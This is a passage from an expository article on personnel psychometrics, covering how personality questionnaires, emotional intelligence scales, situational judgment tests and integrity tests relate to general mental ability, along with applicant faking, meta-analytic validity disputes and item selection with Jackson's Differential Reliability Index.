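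A further analysis used 100 individual HEXACO items in five large datasets. On average, *R* was .17 for the six broad traits, .32 for the 25 facets and .44 for the items. The HEXACO's developers had deliberately excluded items about people's own ability, so the answers concern habits and feelings. Items about cleaning and tidiness had some of the stronger correlations in the meta-analysis, and these were negative.

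Regression can fit chance patterns, especially with 100 predictors. Anglim and colleagues therefore applied the weights from their largest dataset to the other four, which differed in language, type of participant and intelligence test. *R* fell to .06 for the broad traits and .17 for the facets, but was still .29 for the items. The items thus explained about 8% of the variance in intelligence, even though the questionnaire's broad scores correlate with it at .10 or less.

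An employer who scores a questionnaire by computer might choose the item weights that best predict job performance among its current staff. Because ability predicts performance and the answers contain clues to ability, those weights may partly turn the questionnaire into an unintended intelligence test. The low correlations with ability in the published tables apply to the standard trait scores and do not carry over to new ways of combining the same answers.

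Even a fairly standard combination of personality traits can have a disputed correlation with *g*. Desirable traits tend to go together in people's descriptions of themselves, which some researchers summarize as a general factor of personality. Stanek and Ones estimated this factor's corrected correlation with *g* at .36, while Anglim and colleagues observed only .06. Stanek and Ones also put the middle 80% of true correlations across samples between −.03 and .76, so their average is of little use for predicting the correlation for any particular questionnaire.

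### What self-report emotional intelligence measures

Emotional intelligence questionnaires ask people how well they recognize, express and handle emotions. The best known is the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue), which Konstantinos Petrides developed to measure what he calls trait emotional intelligence. In their review *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place*, Hughes and Evans (2018) report that scores on such questionnaires often have near-zero correlations with ability tests of emotional intelligence. This is a clear failure of convergent validity if both are supposed to measure the same thing. Petrides avoids the problem by defining trait emotional intelligence as people's perceptions of their own emotions, which makes it part of personality rather than intelligence.

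It is difficult to show that trait emotional intelligence differs from the personality traits psychologists already measure. Hughes and Evans cite research in which the Big Five accounted for 57% of its variance. They also re-examined a factor analysis of the TEIQue's 15 facets together with a Big Five questionnaire. Five facets loaded on Big Five factors and hardly at all on the emotional intelligence factor. Another six loaded mainly on a Big Five factor or substantially on both. Only four (social awareness, emotion management, emotion expression and empathy) belonged clearly to emotional intelligence. The overlap also shows in the facet names, since the TEIQue and the NEO both have assertiveness and impulsiveness facets.

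A 57% overlap with the Big Five leaves room for a questionnaire to measure something new. If its total score had a reliability of .90, about .33 of the variance would be neither random error nor predictable from the Big Five. The residual score, which is what remains after removing the part the Big Five predicts, would then have a reliability of .33 / .43, or about .77. Hughes and Evans suggest that some of this could come from real traits that the Big Five covers poorly, such as optimism and adaptability. But a reliable residual can also contain a consistent habit of rating oneself highly.

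Self-rated skill is probably part of it. Hughes and Evans recommend removing questionnaire items such as "I would describe myself as a good negotiator", which ask people to judge an ability instead of reporting how they usually feel or behave. Such items mostly add confidence to the score and little real ability, because people judge their emotional skills poorly. In the MSCEIT 2 sample, self-estimates correlated −.07 with test scores.

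The case for using these questionnaires in hiring nevertheless seemed strong at first. Joseph and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?*, recount that earlier reviews had found corrected correlations with job performance as high as .47 and had reported that the questionnaires improved prediction beyond cognitive ability and the Big Five. That would make self-reported emotional intelligence one of the best predictors known. O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues (2011), in *The Relation Between Emotional Intelligence and Job Performance*, compared ability tests, questionnaires based on Mayer and Salovey's four branches, and broader "mixed" questionnaires that also cover traits such as motivation. They found lower corrected correlations, from .24 to .30. A correlation of .47 accounts for 22% of the variance in performance, while correlations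 of .24 to .30 account for 6% to 9%.

Joseph and colleagues examined why the broader, mixed questionnaires predict performance. These questionnaires probably do so because they measure a mixture of things already known to predict it. An item about staying calm measures emotional stability, one about persistence measures conscientiousness, and one about handling colleagues well is in effect a self-rating of job performance. Hughes and Evans report that the mixed questionnaires have little predictive value once researchers control for intelligence, personality and people's perceptions of their own competence. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* draws the same conclusion from Joseph and colleagues' work.

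An employer who measures none of these things could still learn something useful from a single broad questionnaire. But the result undermines the claim that the questionnaires predict performance because they measure a new kind of intelligence. An employer who already uses a personality questionnaire that measures the same things also gains little from their near independence from *g*.

### Why faking could bring ability back

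The self-report format that keeps ability out of a questionnaire's scores also makes the answers easy to distort. Emotion Researcher quotes an item from one emotional intelligence scale, "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", and notes that it is easy to select "I agree". Psychologists call intentional distortion by applicants faking. Faking is harder on an ability test because people cannot choose the correct answer unless they can identify it.

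Faking does harm mainly because applicants inflate their scores by different amounts, which can change their ranking. Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Personality Scores*, explain that most theories attribute these differences to motivation and to the ability to fake well. Applicants have to work out what the employer is assessing, decide which end of the scale the employer prefers for each item, and move their answers toward it. This is partly a reasoning task, so applicants with higher general ability should do it better.

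A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a score *x* is the sum of an honest trait score *t* and a faking gain *f*. If *s* stands for a standard deviation, the correlation between the score and *g* is

$$r_{xg}=\frac{r_{tg}\,s_t+r_{fg}\,s_f}{s_x}$$

Suppose a trait has no true correlation with *g*, and faking gains have half the standard deviation of honest scores, are uncorrelated with them and correlate .30 with *g*. The score's standard deviation rises from 1 to √1.25, or about 1.12, and its correlation with *g* rises from 0 to .15 / 1.12, or about .13. If everyone fakes by the same amount, the standard deviation of the gains, $s_f$, is zero and the correlation does not change. The correlation also stays at zero if gains vary widely but are unrelated to *g*, although faking then adds noise to the score.

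Scores on a questionnaire that anyone can fake may stay more independent of ability than scores on one that only clever applicants can fake. But applicants who are more willing to exaggerate will then score higher, which is not what an employer wants from a measure of conscientiousness.

### How much ability returns

Researchers have measured faking in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. Some subtract people's honest scores from the scores they get when told to respond as applicants, some model faking as a separate factor, and others use scales that detect overly favorable self-descriptions. Schilling and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the laboratory studies in their meta-analysis reported a direct correlation between ability and faking.

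They therefore used a more indirect test. If ability helps people fake, personality scores should correlate more strongly with ability in selection situations than elsewhere. Their data came from 66 studies with 115 samples and 46,265 people. Some were real applicants for jobs or university places, and others were laboratory volunteers who imagined they were applying or were told to fake. The correlations below are corrected for unreliability and, where possible, for the narrow range of ability in some samples.

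| Trait | No selection | All selection samples | Real applicants | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .00 | .13 | .08 | .25 |
| Emotional stability | .04 | .18 | .15 | .21 |
| Extraversion | .00 | .12 | .09 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .06 | .11 | .08 | .16 |
| Openness | .16 | .26 | .21 | .35 |

Every trait correlated more strongly with ability in selection situations, and most strongly in the laboratory. Schilling and colleagues had predicted this order. Volunteers who are told to fake all have a similar reason to do so, so differences in ability determine who fakes well. Real applicants differ in how much they want the job, how honest they are and whether they think the employer will catch them. These differences need not be related to ability, so they weaken its effect. The laboratory correlations are therefore closer to an upper limit on the correlations in hiring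 than to a forecast of them.

The figure for real applicants' conscientiousness is unlikely to be a sampling accident. Schilling and colleagues left out seven very large field samples, which would have dominated the rest of the data. Including them raised the total to more than two million people but only changed the corrected correlation from .084 to .079.

Samples with verbal ability tests gave lower correlations than samples with nonverbal ones for at least three traits. The corrected correlations for conscientiousness were −.05 with verbal tests and .09 with nonverbal ones, and for emotional stability they were .04 and .18. Schilling and colleagues had expected verbal ability to matter most, because people need to understand an item closely to fake it well. The studies using the two kinds of test may have differed in other ways, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that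 faking depends mainly on skill with words.

Anglim and colleagues also compared high-stakes samples, mostly of job applicants, with low-stakes ones, and got a rather different result. Openness correlated less with intelligence in the high-stakes samples, and the correlation between conscientiousness and intelligence stayed near zero. To compare these results with Schilling and colleagues', it helps to use observed correlations throughout, because the corrections nearly double some of the figures.

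| Trait | Low stakes, Anglim and colleagues | High stakes, Anglim and colleagues | No selection, Schilling and colleagues | Real applicants, Schilling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .18 | .06 | .08 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness | −.01 | .01 | .00 | .05 |
| Emotional stability | .08 | .05 | .02 | .10 |
| Extraversion | −.01 | −.01 | .00 | .05 |
| Agreeableness | .01 | −.02 | .03 | .05 |

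For actual applicants, the two meta-analyses give fairly similar estimates. Anglim and colleagues had as few as 11 high-stakes samples, and their estimate of .01 for conscientiousness has a margin of error of about ±.06, which includes Schilling and colleagues' estimate of .05. Their margins of error for openness and emotional stability also include Schilling and colleagues' estimates, but only barely.

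On openness, the two teams disagree mainly about the baseline, which is the correlation with ability when people are not being selected. Schilling and colleagues' low figure comes from 14 samples with about 3,000 people, because they searched only for studies that also involved a selection situation. Anglim and colleagues' figure of .18 is the better estimate, since it rests on at least 178 samples and 79,000 people. Against that baseline, there is no sign that openness correlates more strongly with ability among real applicants. Conscientiousness is a cleaner test because both teams found a baseline of about zero. The observed increase in its correlation with ability is between .02 and .05.

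Faking may raise openness's correlation with ability if more able people fake more, but it also lowers the correlation by obscuring the honest differences that were related to ability. In the model above, faking gains unrelated to ability would lower a correlation of .18 to about .16. That drop is too small to explain the .06 that Anglim and colleagues found, so the rest may reflect sampling error or applicants being similar in ability.

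On present evidence, real incentives only slightly raise the correlation between ability and scores on an ordinary agree-or-disagree questionnaire. If a conscientiousness score correlates .08 with ability among applicants, as in Schilling and colleagues' corrected figures, and ability correlates .50 with performance, this overlap adds .08 × .50 = .04 to the score's correlation with performance. With the laboratory figure of .25, it would add about .13, which could be a large part of the score's apparent validity.

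Some psychologists think this contribution is useful. Schilling and colleagues cite the argument that working out what an employer wants is a valuable skill at work, so applicants who fake well may also perform well. If that is right, faking could change what a questionnaire measures without reducing its criterion validity. The contribution would be less useful to an employer who also gives an ability test.

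### Forced-choice formats

One response to faking is to make the desirable answer harder to find. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose between statements about different traits, such as "I finish my work on time" and "I stay calm under pressure". If the statements sound equally attractive, applicants cannot improve their scores simply by agreeing with everything favorable. Schilling and colleagues cite research that considers the format fairly robust against faking. (Employers can also try to correct scores statistically for socially desirable answering.)

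But the forced-choice format may make any remaining faking depend more on ability, because applicants have to work out which of two attractive traits matters more for the job. Schilling and colleagues used this argument, which draws on 2006 work by Vasilopoulos and colleagues, to predict that forced-choice scores would correlate more strongly with ability than ordinary questionnaire scores do.

The prediction held only for conscientiousness, which correlated .31 with ability in forced-choice questionnaires and .12 in ordinary ones. For emotional stability, the correlation was lower in forced-choice questionnaires (.09) than in ordinary ones (.18). For openness, agreeableness and extraversion, the forced-choice estimates were slightly lower but too imprecise to show a difference.

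This evidence is limited because each trait had only three to seven forced-choice samples, with at most 1,375 people. Schilling and colleagues also had very little information on how reliable forced-choice scales are, so the corrected figures are not strictly comparable. The observed correlations for conscientiousness still differ considerably (.17 and .07), while those for emotional stability are only .07 and .10.

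The mixed pattern might arise because choosing a statement for one trait denies the point to the other. Most applicants can guess that employers want conscientious workers, but abler ones may more consistently choose the conscientious statement when it is paired with another attractive one. This would raise the correlation between ability and conscientiousness while holding down the correlations between ability and the competing traits. If so, which trait score ends up measuring ability could depend on how the statements are paired. Researchers could test this by giving applicants the same statements in different pairings.

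The format can therefore limit exaggeration while making scores depend more on ability. Comparing the average scores of honest respondents and applicants shows whether a questionnaire limits exaggeration. Checking whether the people who still manage to exaggerate are the most able ones requires giving the same applicants an ability test.

### Situational judgment tests

Situational judgment tests provide the clearest comparison between questions about ability and questions about behavior, because both can use the same scenarios. Each item describes a problem at work and lists several responses. For example, a colleague presents your idea as their own in a meeting, and you could object at once, raise it privately afterward, tell the manager or let it go. People given knowledge instructions say which response would be best, while people given behavioral tendency instructions say what they would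 most likely do.

In a 2007 meta-analysis, McDaniel and colleagues found that scores correlated more strongly with cognitive ability when test-takers had to identify the best response than when they had to say what they would do.

The instruction matters because it changes what a truthful answer is. To choose the best response, people have to predict how the colleague, the manager and everyone else will react, and those who reason well should do this better. They only need to know their own habits to say what they would do. A quick-tempered person may understand that a private conversation would work best and still truthfully answer that they would object on the spot. Asking for the best response measures the best judgment people can make, as an ability test does, while asking what they would do is closer to a self-report questionnaire.

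The emotion management questions in the Geneva Emotional Competence Test also ask people what they would do, yet scores on them correlated with some cognitive tests, perhaps because the best strategy depends on the situation. Asking about likely behavior may therefore do less to keep ability from affecting scores when a test rewards different behavior in different situations.

When a job is at stake, the two instructions should also produce more similar answers. Applicants have little reason to admit that they would handle a situation badly, so many will choose the response they think is best whichever question they are asked. If all of them did this, a test of behavioral tendencies would become a test of judgment, and its correlation with ability would rise to that of a judgment test. The best response in a situational judgment test is often less obvious than the desirable answer to "I work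 hard", so ability can have more effect on who finds it.

The results for personality questionnaires suggest that the choice between the two instructions would still make some difference in hiring, though a smaller one than in research without stakes. Real applicants' scores correlated less with ability than volunteers' scores did in laboratory selection studies, so some applicants probably still answer honestly or don't try very hard to impress.

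Under behavioral tendency instructions, an applicant who truthfully reports a bad habit scores lower than one who has the same habit but reports the best response instead. Knowledge instructions remove this penalty because they ask every applicant to identify the best response. An employer can use knowledge instructions and get a score that is easier to interpret but more correlated with ability, or ask about behavior and get a score that depends partly on candor.

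## Integrity tests

Employers give integrity tests to job applicants to predict what psychologists call counterproductive work behavior, which is misconduct at work such as theft, drug use, fighting, unexplained absences and damage to equipment. Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* describes the tests as self-report instruments and bases the case for them on whether people hired with the test misbehave less, on average, than people hired without it. A test can meet that standard and still misjudge many individual applicants.

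Integrity tests require no reasoning and little knowledge, so their scores should be largely unrelated to general mental ability. If so, an employer who already tests ability would still get the full benefit of whatever an integrity test predicts. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much these tests predict.

### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether a cashier who takes $20 from the drawer should lose the job, or how many employees steal from their employers. Some also include questions about applicants' own past thefts and other offenses. Personality-based tests have a hidden purpose. Their questions cover traits such as dependability, adjustment and sociability, and their publishers offer them as predictors of misconduct in general rather than theft alone.

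The Reid Report, an overt test, dates from 1951, and the Personnel Reaction Blank, a personality-based test, from 1954. The use of integrity tests boomed after the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from giving lie detector tests to applicants. Employers who had used the polygraph to screen people for jobs handling cash or goods needed a replacement, and a paper questionnaire was legal and cheap. In *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1990) estimated for Congress that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used such tests.

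### The first large meta-analysis

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a report for a US defense research center, was the first attempt to combine the evidence on all integrity tests. The researchers published the results in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They contacted the publishers and developers of all 43 tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States, and of others that the review had missed. They collected 665 correlations between test scores and outcomes, 222 for job performance and 443 for counterproductive behavior, covering about 576,000 data points. Only 247 of the correlations came from published studies or reviews. Most of the rest came from technical reports and raw data that the test publishers and developers supplied.

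Across all kinds of study, integrity tests had an average corrected correlation of .34 with job performance. Overt tests (.33) and personality-based tests (.35) did about equally well. But many of these studies tested people who already held the job, and employers need to know how well a test works on applicants. Ones and colleagues therefore preferred studies that tested applicants and later collected supervisors' ratings of them. The 23 samples of this kind, with 6,674 people in total, gave a corrected correlation of .41.

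Ones and colleagues' figure of .41 depends heavily on two corrections. The first is for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, for which they used a reliability of .52. The second is for range restriction, which arises because employers see the later performance only of people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Ones and colleagues assumed that the standard deviation of scores in a typical study was 81% of the standard deviation among applicants. The first correction raises an observed correlation of .25 to about .35, and the second raises it to about .42, so .41 corresponds to an observed correlation of roughly .25.

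The corrected average for counterproductive behavior was higher, at .47, but the corrected correlations varied so much across studies (standard deviation .37) that the average is a poor guide to any particular test or workplace. Overt tests averaged .55 and personality-based tests .32. How the studies measured misconduct mattered even more than the type of test.

Ones and colleagues also concluded that faking had not destroyed the tests' validity, because applicants' scores still predicted performance even though applicants had a strong reason to look honest. Among studies that collected supervisors' ratings later, the corrected correlation was higher for applicants (.41) than for current employees (.26).

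### The correlation with ability

Ones and colleagues at first assumed that integrity and general mental ability had a correlation of zero, based on only a handful of studies. In one, an overt test's scores for theft admissions and theft attitudes correlated −.02 and −.03 with general mental ability. In others, the Personnel Reaction Blank correlated −.05 with a vocabulary test, and the Hogan Reliability Scale correlated .07 with the quantitative part of a military aptitude battery and −.09 with the verbal part. Integrity scores also appeared to be unrelated to education. Ones and colleagues said that they had more precise work under way.

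The assumption that integrity tests are independent of general ability has held up well, partly because of what the tests measure. Publishers of personality-based tests claimed to measure moral reasoning, proneness to violence, energy level and other traits, but Ones and colleagues suspected that most of the tests measured conscientiousness. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) report in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* that later research confirmed this, and also found that the scores reflect some agreeableness and emotional stability. In the large meta-analyses of personality and intelligence by Anglim and colleagues and by Stanek and Ones, conscientiousness and agreeableness had almost no correlation with ability, and emotional stability had only a small one. A score that combines these three traits should therefore also have very little correlation with ability.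 Most of this evidence comes from researchers who were not studying integrity tests.

This evidence applies less directly to overt tests, whose questions about theft do not appear in ordinary personality questionnaires. It also comes mostly from people with nothing at stake. Among real applicants, Schilling and colleagues put the corrected correlation between conscientiousness and ability at .08 instead of zero. Presumably, though, almost anyone applying for a job in a shop can work out how to answer questions about stealing, whatever their ability.

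Independence from ability also appeals to employers because it can reduce racial gaps in hiring. Black applicants in the United States have scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on ability tests, but studies found no such gap on integrity tests. Ones and colleagues calculated that weighting the two tests equally would shrink the gap in the combined score by about a third. If an employer hired everyone who scored above the white average, the proportion of Black applicants it hired would rise from about 16% with the ability test alone to 25% with both tests.

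### What an integrity test adds to an ability test

Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring methods by asking how much each would add to an ability test. When two predictors are uncorrelated, they explain separate parts of the variance in performance, so the parts can simply be added. The combined validity *R* is the square root of the total. With Schmidt and Hunter's .51 for ability and the .41 for integrity,

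$$R=\sqrt{.51^{2}+.41^{2}}=\sqrt{.260+.168}\approx .65$$

Adding an integrity test to an ability test raises validity by .14, or 27%, the largest gain from any of the 18 methods paired with an ability test. A work sample test, in which applicants do part of the job, has a validity of .54 when used alone, which is higher than an integrity test's. But it correlates .38 with ability, so the ability test already captures some of what it predicts, and it adds only .12.

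If the two predictors correlate with each other, at $r_{12}$, the formula becomes

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{r_1^{2}+r_2^{2}-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^{2}}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their validities. This makes it possible to check how much depends on the correlation being exactly zero. At .08, the figure for real applicants' conscientiousness, *R* falls only from .65 to .63. Even at .25, which is what Schilling and colleagues found in laboratory studies of faking, it would still be .59. Small errors in the estimated correlation with ability therefore do little damage to the argument.

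The gain from adding an integrity test to an ability test varies with the job. In the data Schmidt and Hunter used, the validity of ability tests ranged from .23 for completely unskilled jobs to .58 for professional and managerial ones. If the integrity test's validity is .41 everywhere, adding it doubles the validity for unskilled jobs, to .47, and raises it by about a fifth for professional jobs, to .71. Ones and colleagues estimated that integrity tests were about as valid for the simplest jobs (.45) as for the most complex (.46), although they had expected the tests to work less well in complex jobs, where people might hide misconduct more skillfully. Only 11 studies covered complex jobs, so this is weak evidence.

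*The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt, 2016) updated the review and still placed ability plus integrity among the best combinations. By then, other psychologists were questioning the corrections behind such figures. Researchers rarely know how restricted the scores were in each study, so they borrow an average from the studies that do report it. This is sound if the reporting studies resemble a random sample of all the studies, but Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that they often do not. Many validity studies test current employees whom the company hired by some other method. Their scores may be hardly restricted, in which case a large correction overstates the test's validity.

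Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of ability tests from .51 to .31, and that of integrity tests from .41 to .31. Sackett called the work a "course correction" in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. On the new estimates, the combined validity is √(.31² + .31²), or about .44, a third lower than Schmidt and Hunter's .65. The revision weakened the case for ability tests much more than the case for adding an integrity test to one. Adding the integrity test still raises validity by .13, almost the same as before, and the gain relative to ability alone has risen from 27% to 41%.

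### Publishers and independent researchers

A more direct challenge to the .41 figure concerned where the data came from. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) responded to complaints that the research lacked rigor and relied on unpublished work by companies that sell the tests. It kept 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test and used scales specific to integrity. Test publishers had written about half of these studies.

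The corrected correlation with job performance was .27 in the publishers' studies and .12 in the others. Schmidt and Hunter explain that the practical value of a hiring test is directly proportional to its validity, so a buyer who believed the publishers' studies would expect a little over twice as much benefit from the test as one who believed the others.

These figures are far below those of Ones and colleagues, partly because the two teams corrected their estimates differently. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' main estimates adjust for unreliable measures of performance but not for range restriction. Adjusting them as Ones and colleagues did raises .27 to about .33 and .12 to about .15. The estimate from the publishers' studies is then almost the same as the .34 that Ones and colleagues found across all study designs. This suggests that the two teams disagree mainly about how much weight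 to give the publishers' evidence, although the match could be partly a coincidence because they included different studies.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had analyzed only part of the available data and had included some scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticized the new meta-analysis for examining one feature of the studies at a time. Publishers' studies might differ from independent ones in several ways at once, for example by testing more applicants or using better outcome measures. A comparison of simple averages cannot separate these influences from the effect of having a publisher as author. Ones and colleagues therefore argued that a higher average in publishers' studies does not by itself show bias.

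Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) made the publishers' case in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They welcomed the finding that the tests predict counterproductive behavior, but blamed the more cautious conclusions on the meta-analysis's limited scope and complained of coding errors. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that they had asked only how well the tests predict individuals' behavior at work, and had chosen studies to fit that question. They found that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met their criteria.

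Ones and colleagues had earlier evidence against bias. In their first meta-analysis, whether a result was published had almost no relation to its size (a correlation of −.02). This suggests that journals did not favor larger results, but it does not show whether test publishers withheld weak ones. Company researchers can publish in journals, and independent researchers can leave studies unpublished. If companies had withheld their weakest studies, those studies would be missing from both the published and the unpublished results in the meta-analysis, and the two sets could still agree.

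Publishers report better results for their integrity tests than independent researchers do, but the evidence doesn't establish why. Publishers have a financial reason to report the more favorable results. Their studies could also be better, because they know their tests well and have access to large groups of applicants. Their complete files, including every study they began and any results they withheld, could largely settle the question. Failing that, publishers and independent researchers could test the same questionnaire on similar applicants, with the analysis fixed in advance. Until then, an employer choosing a test has good reason to give the independent estimate more weight than a simple average would.

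### Admitted and recorded misconduct

The second large gap in the data is between integrity scores' correlations with counterproductive behavior that people admit to and with behavior that others report or record. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .42 with self-reported behavior, but only .11 with reports from other people, such as supervisors, and .15 with employee records. Ones and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction, with .58 for admissions and .32 for outside measures. This is one of the few points on which the two meta-analyses agree.

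Ones and colleagues' detailed results show how much the answer depends on study design. All figures below are corrected correlations.

| Type of test | People tested | Misconduct measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Applicants, followed up later | Theft, from outside measures | .13 |
| Overt | Applicants, followed up later | All misconduct, from outside measures | .39 |
| Personality-based | Applicants, followed up later | All misconduct, from outside measures | .29 |
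| Overt | Applicants, at the time of the test | Theft, admitted | .42 |
| Overt | Applicants, at the time of the test | All misconduct, admitted | .46 |
| Overt | Employees, at the time of the test | All misconduct, admitted | .99 |

The last figure, a corrected correlation of .99, is suspiciously high. It would mean that, apart from random error, an integrity test ranks employees exactly as their own admissions do, and no attitude questionnaire predicts behavior that well. Either the corrections were too large or the test and the list of admissions contained nearly the same questions. Ones and colleagues think employees admit more than applicants do, which would explain why the figure for applicants is lower. In *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones found correlations of .34 to .51 with admitted abuse among students and employees,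 again in studies that collected the test scores and the admissions at about the same time.

People who are frank about small thefts will score worse on an overt test and admit more misconduct than people who conceal everything, so the two measures would correlate even if the test could not predict behavior at all. A rough calculation suggests that frankness plays a part. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual behavior. If integrity scores were related to admissions only because both reflect behavior, a correlation of .42 between scores and admissions would require scores to correlate .84 with behavior (.42 / .50). Ones and colleagues' figure of .58 would require a correlation of 1.16, which is impossible. The true figure for employees may be higher than .50, but it would have to be much higher to explain these results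 without frankness.

Employers never find out about most theft, so their records miss it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores correlated .15 with recorded misconduct. A test that correlated .50 with real misconduct would give the same result if records correlated only .30 with what people really do. The tests therefore probably look too good when judged by admissions and too weak when judged by records, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between. Ones and colleagues tried to allow for poor detection of theft. They calculated that even if outside measures of theft had a reliability of only .30, the .13 in the table would rise no higher than .20.

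In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the two meta-analyses using only studies that tested applicants, measured outcomes later and did not rely on self-reports. Such studies most closely match how employers use the tests. They don't depend on people admitting misconduct, but they still miss misconduct that goes undetected. Far fewer studies meet these criteria, so each side can criticize the other's choice of data but cannot offer clearly better data.

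To illustrate a correlation of .13, suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants would steal and the employer hires the half with the better integrity scores. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the employer rejects about 65 of the 100 thieves, and thieves make up about 7% of the people hired instead of 10%. But about 435 of the 500 rejected applicants would have been honest. The Office of Technology Assessment worried about errors of this kind, and Ones and colleagues answered that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject honest people anyway. They are right, since hiring at random would have turned away 450 honest applicants, but an honest applicant may still mind being rejected because of an honesty test.

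### Why independence was the easier claim to establish

The table below repeats the combined validity calculation with each of the estimates for job performance, assuming that integrity and ability are uncorrelated. The estimates were corrected in somewhat different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Integrity test's validity | With ability at .51 | Gain | With ability at .31 | Gain |
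|---|---|---|---|---|
| .41 (Ones and colleagues, applicants) | .65 | .14 | .51 | .20 |
| .31 (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) | .60 | .09 | .44 | .13 |
| .27 (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, publishers) | .58 | .07 | .41 | .10 |
| .12 (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, others) | .52 | .01 | .33 | .02 |

The gain from an integrity test ranges from almost nothing to .20, although the test's correlation with ability is zero in every row. An employer who believes the independent studies can accept all the findings on integrity and *g* and still decide the test is not worth buying.

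Researchers settled the question of whether integrity tests correlate with ability but kept arguing about the tests' validity, partly because validity is much harder to check. Measuring the correlation with ability takes an ability test and an hour of people's time. To check validity, researchers need an employer willing to wait months and share its records, and a measure of misconduct that catches people who are trying to hide it. Often only the test's publisher can arrange this. Validity estimates also depend more on statistical corrections. Adjusting for unreliability and range restriction works much like multiplication, so a correlation near zero stays near zero whichever adjustments a researcher prefers, while an observed correlation of .25 with job performance can reasonably become .35 or .42.

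## Selecting items to remove a general factor

Integrity tests are nearly independent of ability because their questions demand little reasoning. When an unwanted factor does influence answers throughout a test, the test maker can keep the items that reflect it least and drop or replace the rest. Two personality questionnaires show what this does to a scale. The unwanted factor in one was social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself favorably, and in the other it was a general unhappiness that affects answers about almost every psychiatric symptom. Neither factor is ability, but the arithmetic of choosing items is the same for any factor.

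### Jackson's index for choosing items

In the 1960s the psychologist Douglas Jackson built the Personality Research Form, a true-false questionnaire about needs such as achievement, dominance and order. People tend to agree with flattering statements, so a scale full of them partly measures how favorably people present themselves. Jackson wrote many more items than he needed and compared two correlations for each one, its correlation with its own scale ($r_{is}$) and its correlation with a separate scale of social desirability ($r_{id}$). He combined them in the Differential Reliability Index:

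$$\text{DRI}=\sqrt{r_{is}^{2}-r_{id}^{2}}$$

The index subtracts the variance an item shares with desirability from the variance it shares with its scale, then takes the square root. An item that correlates .50 with its scale and .30 with desirability scores √(.25 − .09) = .40. An item with correlations of .45 and .10 scores √(.2025 − .01), or about .44, so a test maker using the index prefers it even though it is a slightly weaker measure of the trait. If an item correlates more strongly with desirability than with its scale, the number under the root is negative and the test maker drops the item.

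Because of the squaring, a small correlation with desirability costs an item very little, but small correlations add up across a scale. If *n* items correlate $\bar r$ with one another on average, and each correlates $r_{id}$ with desirability, the total score's correlation with desirability is

$$r_{\text{total}}=\frac{n\,r_{id}}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\bar r}}$$

If 20 items correlate .15 with one another and each correlates .30 with desirability, their total correlates .68 with desirability. If each item correlates only .10 with desirability, the total still correlates .23. A test maker could bring the total's correlation to zero by balancing items at +.10 against items at −.10, but the index does not account for sign, so using it does not by itself produce this balance.

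The index also takes no account of why an item correlates with desirability. Suppose a trait itself correlates .40 with desirability, and the items correlate with desirability only because they measure the trait. Every item's index is then .92 of its correlation with the scale (√(1 − .40²) ≈ .92), so the ranking of the items doesn't change and the index does no harm. But the index can distort a scale when some facets of the trait are more flattering than others. For example, claiming to keep promises is probably more flattering than claiming to keep a tidy desk, so a conscientiousness scale built with the index could end up with too many items about desks.

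Jackson's finished scales did well by the usual standards. They were internally consistent and agreed moderately with ratings by people who knew the respondents. This is not strong evidence for the index itself, because he also took unusual care to define each need and write items that fit the definition.

### Distress throughout the MMPI

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-false questionnaire for psychiatric assessment, had a much larger general factor to remove. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley, who published it in the 1940s, compared the answers of patients with a particular diagnosis with those of people with none, and kept the items that separated the two groups. Items about worry, sadness or poor concentration separate almost any group of patients from healthy people, so many of them ended up on several scales. Nichols (2006), in *The Trials of Separating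 Bath Water From Baby*, counts 259 items on the eight main clinical scales, 101 of them on more than one.

In records from about 52,500 patients, Nichols found an average correlation of .59 among the eight scales. The overlap was greatest between Schizophrenia and Psychasthenia (an old term for anxiety with obsessive doubts), which share 75% or more of their variance in some samples. A high score on either scale shows that something is wrong but is a poor guide to what. But Nichols cites a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg in which a simple index based on the difference between the two scores sorted neurotic from psychotic profiles better than experienced psychologists did.

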